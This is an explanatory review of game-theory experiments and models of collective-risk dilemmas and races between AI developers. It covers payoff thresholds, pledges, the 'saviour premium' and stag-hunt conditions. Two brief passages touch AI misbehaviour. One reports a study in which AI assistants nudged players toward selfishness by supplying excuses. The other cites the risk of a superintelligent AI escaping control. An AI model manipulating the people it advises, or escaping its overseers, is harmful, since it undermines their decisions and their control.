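Leading AI developers differ in money, computing power and progress. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, compared equal and unequal groups facing a 50 percent risk of loss. They ran 40 groups of six, and a computer made the players' choices for the first three rounds. In equal groups, it gave €2 per round for each player. In unequal groups, it gave €4 per round for each of three players and nothing for the other three, which left the first three poorer than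 the rest when players began choosing for themselves. In half of the groups of each kind, players could also announce twice how much they meant to give.

| | No pledges | Non-binding pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

The equal groups without pledges did much better than Milinski's groups at the same loss risk. One likely reason is that the computer had already contributed €6 of each player's money. From that point, reaching the target left each player with €20, while giving nothing more left each with €17 on average. Cooperating therefore had a slightly higher average payoff, and half of the groups reached the target.

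Inequality did the most harm when players could not communicate. When players could make pledges, the number of unequal groups that succeeded rose from two to six, which suggests that pledges undid much of the harm, but there were too few groups to be sure. Early giving by rich players mattered a great deal. In the first round in which they could choose how much to give, they gave an average of €3.17 in unequal groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in those that failed. Poor players were unwilling to make up for rich players who gave less. The two also disagreed about what was fair, with 90 percent of poor players saying the rich should give more, compared with 62 percent of rich players.

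By analogy, a leading developer that showed restraint first could make it easier for others to follow. But a developer that slows down may lose its lead, whereas a rich player who gave more in this game did not become poorer than the others.

Group size also matters. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar game, played by 351 students in Kunming with a 50 percent risk of loss. In some groups, players could answer a few yes-or-no questions between rounds to tell the others anonymously whether they were hopeful, were satisfied with progress and wanted more action.

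| Group size | Success without signals | Success with signals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | about 10% | about 20% |

Groups that fell behind without signals tended to give up, whereas groups with signals kept trying, and those that still failed mostly did so by a small margin. The signals worked by keeping the more cooperative players from becoming discouraged, and had little effect on committed free-riders. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in northern China and then with volunteers from 33 countries, with nearly the same success rates both times.

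This experiment also comes closest to measuring perceived risk. The players who could send signals knew that their group had a 50 percent chance of losing its money if it missed its target. Late in the game, 60.6 percent of them said the money would be lost if they fell short. Wang and colleagues suggest that a "healthy dose of unwarranted fear" may promote action. The evidence for this is weak because they asked only the groups that could communicate, and communication alone could explain those groups' success.

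Talk can also undermine cooperation. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, recruited 1,283 people to play five rounds in groups of about five, with an 80 percent chance of losing a round's earnings if the group missed that round's target. In some groups, each player chatted with an AI assistant before deciding how much to contribute. Assistants that argued for generosity raised contributions and success at first, but the effect faded after a few rounds. Assistants that supplied excuses for selfishness had a larger and much longer-lasting effect. If the same is true among AI executives, arguments for racing may influence them more, and for longer, than arguments for stopping.

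### Language models as players

Language models have also played Milinski's game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* describes 3,950 games with five models, mostly cheaper ones that companies might deploy in large numbers. In one set, six copies of the same model played together, and the risk of loss ranged from zero to 100 percent across games.

Four of the five models gave roughly their fair share at every positive level of risk. By contrast, human groups had gone from no successes at 10 percent risk to five in ten at 90 percent. Four models also gave at zero risk, when there was no loss to avert. The exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave nothing at zero risk and its usual share at every other level.

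Misunderstanding the game does not fully explain the models' contributions. When asked separately which plan would earn more, three of the models usually answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount. When the instructions stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna began to respond to the risk, giving about 8 of its 40 units at a 10 percent risk and 20 at a 90 percent risk. The other models still didn't raise their contributions much as the risk grew.

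In mixed groups, one player who gave less could make the group miss the target if the others gave only what was needed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 2 units in nearly every round and never missed the target when it played with copies of itself. When Qwen3-235B, which tended to give nothing in the last round, replaced one of the six players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave a little more than necessary, so they could still reach the target with Qwen3-235B as a member. An agreement among developers that left no margin would be just as vulnerable to one developer defecting at the end.

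The experiment also supports the warning that copying the most successful player works badly when everyone is in one group. The researchers used the models' earnings to calculate which models would spread if players copied higher earners. In a population of six, the model that contributed least came to dominate, and at a 90 percent loss risk the success rate was 47 percent, compared with 76 percent if models were picked at random. In a population of 30 playing in many groups, the fair-share model prevailed at moderate and high risk. But Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested strategies written by language models and found that copying the best earners drove larger groups towards selfishness.

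None of this is good evidence about how frightened people behave, since a model's steady contributions may only reflect its training or the wording of its instructions. It would matter more if companies began delegating negotiations to such systems. An agent that cooperates well with copies of itself might act the same way even if the danger or its partners changed.

### How far this applies to AI developers

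Players in these experiments could not profit from one another's failure, whereas a developer might. The games still indicate how much a self-interested player should give up to prevent a disaster. If players can lose only what they hold, a player whose contribution decides the outcome should give up at most a share of its endowment equal to p, the probability of loss. If a disaster also inflicts a further loss of D, measured against a prize of 1, the limit becomes p × (1 + D). With p at 10 percent and D at 5, a developer could justify sacrificing 60 percent of the prize, provided the sacrifice prevented the disaster.

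A severe enough disaster may also make joint restraint possible despite uncertainty about the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous. The dividing line in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment moves with the size of the loss. Had their players stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at about 158 chips, and even the widest range would have left them in a stag hunt. Developers who regard the catastrophe as many times worse than losing the race might be in that position, but those who see it as roughly equivalent to losing their company probably are not.

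Developers have some advantages over the students. Only a few developers are at the frontier, their executives can say far more than a yes-or-no question allows, and they meet again with every new generation of systems. Wang and colleagues' groups of three succeeded more than nine times in ten with much less to help them. But Barrett and Dannenberg's players could also announce their plans, and they still failed once each had a reason to give less than the others.

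The students also agreed on the probability of loss, because the experimenter had told them what it was and would carry out the threat. AI developers disagree about the probability of disaster, and a developer that privately puts it at 5 percent has no reason to join a pact that makes sense only at 50 percent. The students stood to lose at most a modest sum of money, and no laboratory can test how people behave when they could lose everything and would not get another try.

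## The case that a shared disaster does not slow a race and may speed it

Unlike the players in the laboratory games, a developer in a race may have to choose between deploying first and watching a rival deploy first. If a shared disaster is just as likely and just as bad either way, the developer's fear of it is no reason to prefer either choice.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models this idea as a race between the United States and China to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of thinking people can. The same arithmetic applies to two companies.

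### How the disaster cancels out

Each player can deploy its AI at a cost I, and the first to do so ends the race. With probability s the AI is safe, and the first to deploy wins a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. The safety probability s is simply 1 − p, where p is the disaster probability. In the winner-take-all version, the other player, or follower, gets no share of the prize. The average payoffs are

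first to deploy: sV − (1 − s)D − I

follower: −(1 − s)D.

Both payoffs contain the term (1 − s)D, so it cancels from their difference. Going first is better by sV − I, whatever D is. A player therefore prefers to go first whenever the prize V is worth more than I/s, the race threshold.

A player with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, which is worth zero. Deploying is then worthwhile only if the prize exceeds the break-even threshold, (I + (1 − s)D)/s, which rises with the size of the disaster, D. The thresholds below assume that the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and that deployment costs 10.

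| Disaster severity (D) | Race threshold | Break-even threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 250 |

If the prize is worth 30 and D is 100, going first is worth −6 on average and following is worth −20. A player that expects its rival to deploy will therefore go first, even though its expected payoff is negative. If D is 1,000, the payoffs are −186 and −200, and going first is still better by 14.

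Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Its size is the break-even threshold minus the race threshold, or (1 − s)D/s. (Tan subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.) The region widens as the disaster becomes more severe, but only because the break-even threshold rises. Nobody deploys for a smaller prize than before, so the race does not speed up. With a prize of 30, a player in this race deploys at every level of severity. Deploying is worth 4 when D is 50, and would make sense even without a rival, but it brings an expected loss when D is 100.

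A higher disaster *probability* does delay deployment, even in this model. If s falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the race threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, because an unsafe AI wins no prize. The effect is weak when the prize is much larger than the cost of deploying. With a prize of 1,000 and a cost of 10, a player would still go first unless it thought the chance of disaster was above 99 percent.

### When severity still counts

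The cancellation holds only if waiting gives a player no protection. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that refrains from a first strike can expect peace as long as the other side fears retaliation. Waiting is then worth about zero rather than −(1 − s)D, so the threshold for attacking equals the break-even threshold above and rises as war becomes more destructive.

The severity of a disaster would also affect the decision to race if some of the loss fell only on whoever deployed. Tan proposes requiring developers to deposit money before they deploy and forfeit it if they release a system without an independent safety certificate. In the model, a private penalty of 100 for an unsafe AI raises the race threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. This is still too low for the players' combined interest, because they lose 2D in total in a disaster. When D is 100, deployment benefits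 them jointly only if the prize is above 62.5, and a penalty of 200 would raise the race threshold to that level.

In general, the penalty has to be 2D, twice the cost of the disaster. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, so the rule is more practical for accidents that society would survive. A developer might also accept the penalty if the alternative were to lose everything to a rival.

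Sharing the prize, by contrast, reduces the advantage of going first. If the follower receives a share f of the prize, the race threshold becomes I/((1 − 2f)s). A 40 percent share raises the threshold to 62.5, and an equal split removes the reason to race. Each player would then deploy only if deploying was worthwhile in itself, and the full severity of the disaster would count in that decision.

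### Fear of a less careful rival

So far both players have had the same chance of causing a disaster. Tan also considers a player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a motive that Tan attributes to several AI company leaders. Going first now gives it a better chance of avoiding disaster. If its own safety probability is s₁ and it puts the rival's at s₂, going first is better by

s₁V − I + D(s₁ − s₂).

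Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the severity of the disaster multiplied by the difference in safety, and it lowers the race threshold to

(I − D(s₁ − s₂))/s₁.

The table gives this threshold for several pairs of beliefs, again with a deployment cost of 10.

| Own safety probability | Rival's safety probability | D = 0 | D = 50 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
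| 0.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 14.3 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

In the second row, fear does speed the race. When D is 100, the developer would pay up to 10 to deploy a system with no commercial value and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, because it thinks the rival's system would have a 30 percent chance. The developer would pay more if D were larger.

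The third row gets less attention but follows from the same formula. A developer who thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to let the rival go first, and that reason is stronger when the disaster would be more severe. Severity therefore has no fixed effect on the speed of a race, because it magnifies whatever difference in safety the developer believes exists. If two developers each believe they are the more careful one, at least one is wrong, but both deploy sooner.

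Tan expects "warning shots", meaning AI accidents that are serious but not fatal to everyone, to do little to slow a race because they would mainly raise estimates of D. If developers distrust each other, Tan expects such accidents to speed it up. But an accident is also evidence about how likely a disaster is. A developer that concluded nobody's methods were as safe as it had thought would move from the first row of the table to the last and deploy later. One that blamed the accident on a competitor's carelessness would move to the second row and deploy sooner. The effect would depend on whose system failed and whether other developers thought the same thing could happen to them.

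The premium also depends on the first deployment stopping the rival, which it does in Tan's model because it ends the race. If a careless competitor could still deploy its own system a few months later, the danger from that system would remain, and the premium for going first would be smaller or disappear.

### What waiting could be worth

The follower's payoff is what a developer gets if its rival deploys now. Tan compares it with the payoff from going first at the same date. This comparison leaves out the possibility that both hold back while safety improves.

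Safety does improve with time elsewhere in the model. Tan sets s equal to 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of learning. Under this formula, doubling the research time squares the probability of disaster, so a 20 percent risk would fall to 4 percent. But Tan calculates the thresholds for a given s at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to future research.

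The omission matters even if safety never improves. Suppose the prize is worth 30, and a developer thinks that if it holds back, its rival might too. Then neither deploys and both get zero. The table shows how likely the rival must be to deploy for the developer to do better by going first. The developer's own system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The rival's system has the same chance in the middle column and a 30 percent chance in the last column.

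| Disaster severity (D) | Rival equally careful | Rival less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | any probability | any probability |
| 100 | above 30% | above 20% |
| 1,000 | above 93% | above 62% |
| extremely large | nearly 100% | above 67% |

When D is 50, deploying is worthwhile in itself, so the rival's plans make no difference. As the disaster becomes more severe, the developer needs to be more certain that the rival will deploy, because going first creates an avoidable danger if the rival would have held back. Tan's result and the saviour premium are both special cases in which the developer is completely certain that the rival will deploy. A developer who cared only about preventing disaster should go first only if the chance that its rival would deploy exceeded the ratio of its own disaster probability to the rival's, which is two thirds here.

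A good argument for Tan's assumption, however, is that mutual waiting can unravel. If both developers planned to wait until the danger had fallen to 4 percent, each would gain by deploying a day earlier, because it would be sure of winning and the danger would be hardly any greater. Its rival would expect this and plan to deploy the day before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date, until the prize no longer justifies deploying. A more severe disaster would not stop the unraveling, because one more day of research barely reduces the danger.

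This argument assumes that a tiny head start is enough to win. If developers can deploy only at intervals, with time for useful safety research in between, severity matters again. Suppose the prize is still 30 and the danger still 20 percent, and both developers wait for one interval and then race with an equal chance of winning. When D is 100, a developer does better by waiting than by going first now if the extra research reduces the danger to below 13.9 percent. When D is 1,000, the danger only has to fall to 19.3 percent. This is a stag hunt, since a developer who expects its rival to deploy immediately should still do the same. But the more severe the disaster, the smaller the safety improvement needed to make mutual waiting worthwhile.

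*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy in the first period, which brings a larger market share, or spend that period testing. When an unsafe system is fairly unlikely, both may deploy too early. As it becomes more likely, fewer firms deploy early than would maximize their joint profit, partly because each hopes to learn from the other's release. When the probability is high enough, neither deploys early.

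Choi and colleagues also found cases in which rushing was only one of several equilibria, and firms rushed because they feared missing out. But a firm in their model bears losses only from harm its own system causes, and it can withdraw the system after one period. Their result therefore supports the idea that a private, recoverable risk encourages caution, but it provides little evidence about a shared catastrophe.

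*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms can slow down or speed up at any time while safety research advances, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium when the danger is high enough. Tan's cancellation therefore requires both that the disaster is shared and that the firms have no useful opportunity to wait.

### More rivals and less left for safety

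Developers choose how much to spend on safety as well as when to deploy, so competition can raise the probability of disaster itself. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but delays AGI. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and increases the chance that AGI, once it arrives, causes a disaster.

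They also identified a critical number of firms. Below that number, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Tan's payoffs can illustrate this. With a prize of 30, a deployment cost of 10 and a D of 100, winning is worth 7 if competition is mild and the disaster probability is 10 percent. If more competitors push the probability to 20 percent, winning is worth −6, but losing to an equally dangerous rival is worth −20, so the firms keep racing.

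Dziuda gave the same explanation to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A disaster affects firms whether or not they compete, she said, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Bueno de Mesquita added that such firms may favour regulation out of self-interest, because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up.

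Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on which side of a critical number the count of firms falls. According to the Harris School, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms have room to spend on both speed and safety. Limiting access to computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms, although it might help in one with many.

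A year earlier, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) had reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In Polborn's model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, and the loosest developer determines the chance of catastrophe for everyone. Any stricter developer can improve its chance of winning by loosening its restrictions, without adding to the danger. The severity of the catastrophe cancels out for that developer, just as it does in Tan's model, so all developers end up equally loose.

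Severity does matter to a developer that considers going further than the rest, because it would then increase the danger to itself. Polborn works out the result for a danger that rises in proportion to looseness. With two identical developers, the disaster probability in the safest equilibrium is

p = av/(av + 4 + 2v),

where v is the value of the prize divided by the severity of the disaster, and a measures how decisive a technological advantage is. If a is 3, a developer whose system is 10 percent stronger than its rival's has about 1.3 times the rival's chance of winning. If a is 30, it has about 17 times the rival's chance.

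| Prize compared with disaster | Advantage matters moderately (a = 3) | Advantage is decisive (a = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 6.7% | 42% |
| One hundredth | 0.7% | 6.9% |

Making the disaster ten times as severe considerably reduces the danger in both columns. But even developers who consider the disaster ten times as bad as the prize is good would accept a 42 percent chance of it if a small advantage decided the race. There is also a worse equilibrium, which exists however severe the disaster is, in which every developer drops all restrictions. No single developer can then reduce the danger by becoming careful, much as a lone contributor in the collective-risk dilemma cannot save its group.

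Polborn found that a race is most dangerous with two rivals, as long as a developer values the prize no more than it fears the disaster. With five rivals instead of two, the 42 percent falls to 32 percent, because a developer that loosens safety slightly is then less likely to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found, by contrast, that more firms increase the danger, and Gan got the same result with different assumptions. In Gan's calibrated example, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

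The models disagree partly because they treat the danger differently. In Polborn's model, the developer that sets the level of risk takes into account all the risk it would add by going further, however many rivals it has. In Gan's main version, each lab contributes an equal part of the industry's danger, so a lab deciding whether to speed up counts only half of the danger it would add to its own work if there are two labs, and a third if there are three. The shared disaster therefore deters each lab less as more labs join, but it still deters them. Because the results depend so much on the setup, these models are a poor guide to whether having fewer AI companies would be safer.

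Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments. They argue that if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, firms in this game decide only once, so the benefit does not depend on a threat to resume racing later.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. A commitment that makes one developer's system safer does change them. If a developer puts its own safety probability at 0.8 and comes to believe that its rival's has risen from 0.8 to 0.9, its race threshold doubles from 12.5 to 25 when D is 100, and rises to 137.5 when D is 1,000. The more severe the disaster, the stronger the developer's reason not to race against the safer rival. This holds only if the developer believes the commitment.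 If it thinks the rival is breaking its promise, the saviour premium returns and fear of disaster gives the developer a reason to race.

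## The case that enough risk makes restraint the selfish choice

Tan's cancellation applies fully only to a developer that is sure its rival will deploy. Several authors argue that once the danger is high enough, a selfish developer will prefer restraint if it trusts its rival to hold back too.

### Building or pausing

Papenhausen (2026) argues in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that the AI race, which commentators often call a prisoner's dilemma, is one only when the danger is low. In this model, two players each decide whether to pause or to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If neither builds, both get 0. A player that builds a safe system first gains W, and its rival loses L. With probability p, the first system instead causes a disaster, and each player loses D. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. Only the first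 system counts, because Papenhausen assumes it could defeat or prevent any later one.

Player A's average payoffs are:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | −(1 − p)L − pD |
| **A builds** | (1 − p)W − pD | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD |

If B pauses, A gains by building only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD. The two are equal when

p = W/(W + D).

Below this crossover, A does better by building whatever B does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, A prefers to pause if B pauses.

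If B builds, A's expected harm from disaster is pD whether or not A builds, so it cancels out of A's choice, as in Tan's model. Building then leaves A better off by (1 − p)(W + L)/2 on average, which is positive unless disaster is certain. Mutual building therefore remains an equilibrium on both sides of the crossover.

Papenhausen sets W equal to L, reasoning that the winner takes from the loser. If both are 1 and a disaster is nine times as bad as losing, the crossover is 10 percent. The table gives A's payoffs below and above that point.

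| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| A builds, B pauses | 0.5 | −1 |
| A pauses, B builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At 5 percent, A does better by building whether B pauses (0.5 rather than 0) or builds (−0.45 rather than −1.4), so both build and end up worse off than if they had both paused. At 20 percent, building alone is worse than pausing together. The game is now a stag hunt, and an agreement to pause would need no penalties, only good evidence that the other side was keeping it.

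The crossover depends heavily on how bad a disaster would be. Hunter Ash, whose argument Papenhausen quotes, wrote that restraint cannot work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That is roughly right if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, which puts the crossover at 50 percent. If a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1 percent.

Even past the crossover, the players may not pause. With W and L equal to 1, A gains pD − (1 − p) by pausing if B also pauses, and loses 1 − p by pausing if B builds. A should therefore pause only if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above (1 − p)/(pD).

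| Disaster probability | Confidence needed, D = 9 | Confidence needed, D = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | building is always better | 49% |
| 5% | building is always better | 19% |
| 12% | 81% | 7% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |

As in the collective-risk dilemma, greater risk leaves the bad equilibrium in place but reduces the trust that players need to escape it.

Papenhausen points out that L does not affect the crossover, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does mean players need more trust. If losing to the rival were as bad as the disaster, with L and D both at 9, then at a disaster probability of 20 percent A would have to be 80 percent sure that B would show restraint, rather than 44 percent sure.

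Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more, and Papenhausen concludes that an agreement should be feasible given the AI leaders' own views. But that depends on how much they value winning. One reader commented on the post that, for an individual leader, fast progress could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If that prospect raised W to 9, the crossover would be 50 percent.

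A strong leader also has less reason to want a pause. If A has an 80 percent chance of finishing first when both build, and W and L are 1 and D is 9, then A prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause whenever the disaster probability is below 6.25 percent. The crossover stays at 10 percent because it depends only on what A would do if B paused.

Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational for each side only if it expects the other to show restraint too.

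### When the alternative is a slower race

Developers who reject a full pause might still agree to go more slowly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assumes that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Accelerating improves a country's chance of developing AGI first, but if either country accelerates, they share a loss of roughly p × D.

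Let x be the chance that a country at the baseline pace still arrives first when its rival accelerates. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

(0.5 − x) × (payoff for arriving first − payoff for arriving second) < shared cost.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other does not. Suppose arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 2, and x is 20 percent. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of arriving first from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 2.4. If the shared cost is 2, both countries accelerate and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 3, neither gains by accelerating alone.

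When speed has less effect on who wins, less danger is needed to make restraint stable. If a country at the baseline pace still had a 40 percent chance of winning, accelerating would gain only 0.8, so any shared harm above that would make restraint stable. But mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium too, for the same reason that mutual building is in Papenhausen's model.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the costs and benefits alike, and their condition suggests that this assumption matters. If one country puts the shared cost at 3 and its rival puts it at 2, the rival will accelerate whatever the other does. The more worried country, if it knows this, should accelerate too, so in this model fear on one side alone has no effect on the race.

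They also consider a longer race, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress before then. Suppose the chance of AGI is 10 percent a round and each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. If a country accelerating alone earned an extra 0.1 in every round without AGI, the shared cost would have to exceed 3.3 instead of 2.4 for restraint to be stable. If the baseline pace instead earned slightly more, restraint could be stable even at a cost of 2. Revenue from each new release may therefore matter as much as the prize for reaching AGI, particularly if AGI is far off.

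In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) obtained a bleaker result from a series of games between the United States and China. The first, a prisoner's dilemma, ended in mutual sabotage. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike each made the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root included existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

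### When one developer is ahead

The players in Papenhausen's main model and in the RAND model are equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, allows one of two states to be ahead. It also treats a pause differently. A pausing state takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it can still win, and if it wins there is no disaster. A racing state is more likely to win, but its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. In the harshest version, the winner takes everything, so a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0.

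Roussel and colleagues found four possible outcomes, depending on the size of the lead and the severity of the disaster. Their formulas give the following ranges when the states are fairly confident about what it takes to build superintelligence. The leader in the last column has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Outcome | Equal states | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
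| Preemption: both race | D below 1.6 | D below 1.4 |
| Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races | never | D from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust: both pause or both race | D from 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Safe harmony: both pause | D above 8.9 | D above 3.6 |

Subversion happens because the leader has a good chance of winning even at a careful pace. Pausing while the laggard races lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, but it also cuts the overall probability of disaster from 15 to about 6 percent. The laggard would have only a 12 percent chance of winning if it paused too, and racing raises that to 38 percent, so it must fear disaster much more before it gives up racing. If D rises from 1 to 2 for both states, only the leader slows down.

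In this model, unlike Papenhausen's and RAND's, a severe enough disaster eliminates the racing equilibrium. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning, so pausing lowers the overall risk of disaster from 15 to 12.3 percent. When D is above 8.9, that reduction outweighs the better chance of winning that the state gives up. The result assumes that a careful competitor can still finish first and that its system would be perfectly safe.

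Restraint also becomes easier if cutting corners gives less of an advantage. Equal states have a racing equilibrium only if D is below 8.9, and that threshold falls to 2.2 when Roussel and colleagues' measure of technological uncertainty doubles. Making victory less valuable has a similar but smaller effect, lowering the threshold to 5.9 if the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning.

### Whether the prize is worth the danger

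All these thresholds depend on how large the disaster is relative to the prize, and people who come to fear powerful AI may also come to value it more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments that understood AGI well enough to worry about its safety would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake. If W and D grew by the same factor, the crossover W/(W + D) would not change.

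Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the assumptions behind a race also make it more dangerous. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed opponent, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

If a rival state saw that the developer was about to gain such an advantage, it would have a strong reason to attack first, perhaps by striking data centers. The rival would not attack if it did not understand what was coming, but then it would not be racing either. The developer could try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work at the necessary scale. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

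Loss of control would also become more severe, because an AI that could defeat the world's armies would be extremely dangerous if it escaped. It would become more likely too, because the AI would probably have gained its advantage through a sudden jump in ability, leaving researchers little time to adapt their safety methods. Finally, if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would gain enormous power over their own country, which Katzke and Futerman regard as a threat to democracy in the United States.

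Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. One of their examples suggests how much the United States might have to trust China before holding back. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States does not. The example counts loss of control and a Chinese victory as equally bad for the United States, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. If the chance of losing control were 40 percent, that threshold would fall to 60 percent.

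This is why Katzke and Futerman so strongly emphasize ways to verify an agreement. Their argument applies less well to companies, because a company can profit from a lead far too small to threaten another country's security. It may therefore be tempted to race even when doing so carries no danger of war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the value of winning the race. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone has a payoff of 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. After describing the dangers of a race, they lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone has a higher payoff than mutual restraint. Restraint is stable only if the danger or the low value of winning also brings the payoff from racing alone below 3.

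Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Advanced AI might easily overpower a country with today's systems, but not one only a few months behind. A large lead would be hard to keep, since a well-resourced state could steal the model or learn from its public version. A country falling far behind could also sabotage its rival's data centers or attack them with missiles. In Papenhausen's table, halving both W and L to 0.5 lowers the crossover from 10 to about 5 percent when D is 9. Companies might still race for profits, but on their argument there is much less reason to treat coming second as ruinous.

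They also object to treating the rival's choice as fixed. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but argue that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. This influence could support restraint even below the crossover. In Papenhausen's game at a 5 percent risk, suppose B will certainly build if A builds. A then gets −0.45 by building. If A pauses, it gets 0 if B also pauses and −1.4 if B builds, so pausing is better for A if B is more than 68 percent likely to pause too. A payoff table in which both sides choose once, without seeing the other's move, leaves out this influence.

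### A race in which firms can respond

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms that care only about profits could slow to a safe pace without government intervention if each could see what the other was doing and change its own speed at any time.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The *gap above safety* is the more advanced firm's capability minus this threshold.

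Both firms face danger only when the gap is positive. The hazard is the rate at which a disaster arrives, so a constant hazard of 0.5 gives about a 39 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time. The hazard may also rise as the gap widens. During a pause, the hazard continues until the safety threshold catches up, because existing systems remain unsafe. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

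A firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, where α is larger than β. Firms discount future profits at rate r, and development costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a pattern in which both firms always race with one in which they sometimes hold back. In the second pattern, firms that are level at the safety threshold advance together at speed g. If they are level and slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides whether and when to wait.

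Their Theorem 1 divides the possibilities into three regions. With a constant hazard, these are:

- *Below (1 − g)(α − β):* always racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not.
- *Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:* both patterns are equilibria.
- *Above (1 − g)α:* pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not.

If the hazard rises with the gap, the theorem uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable.

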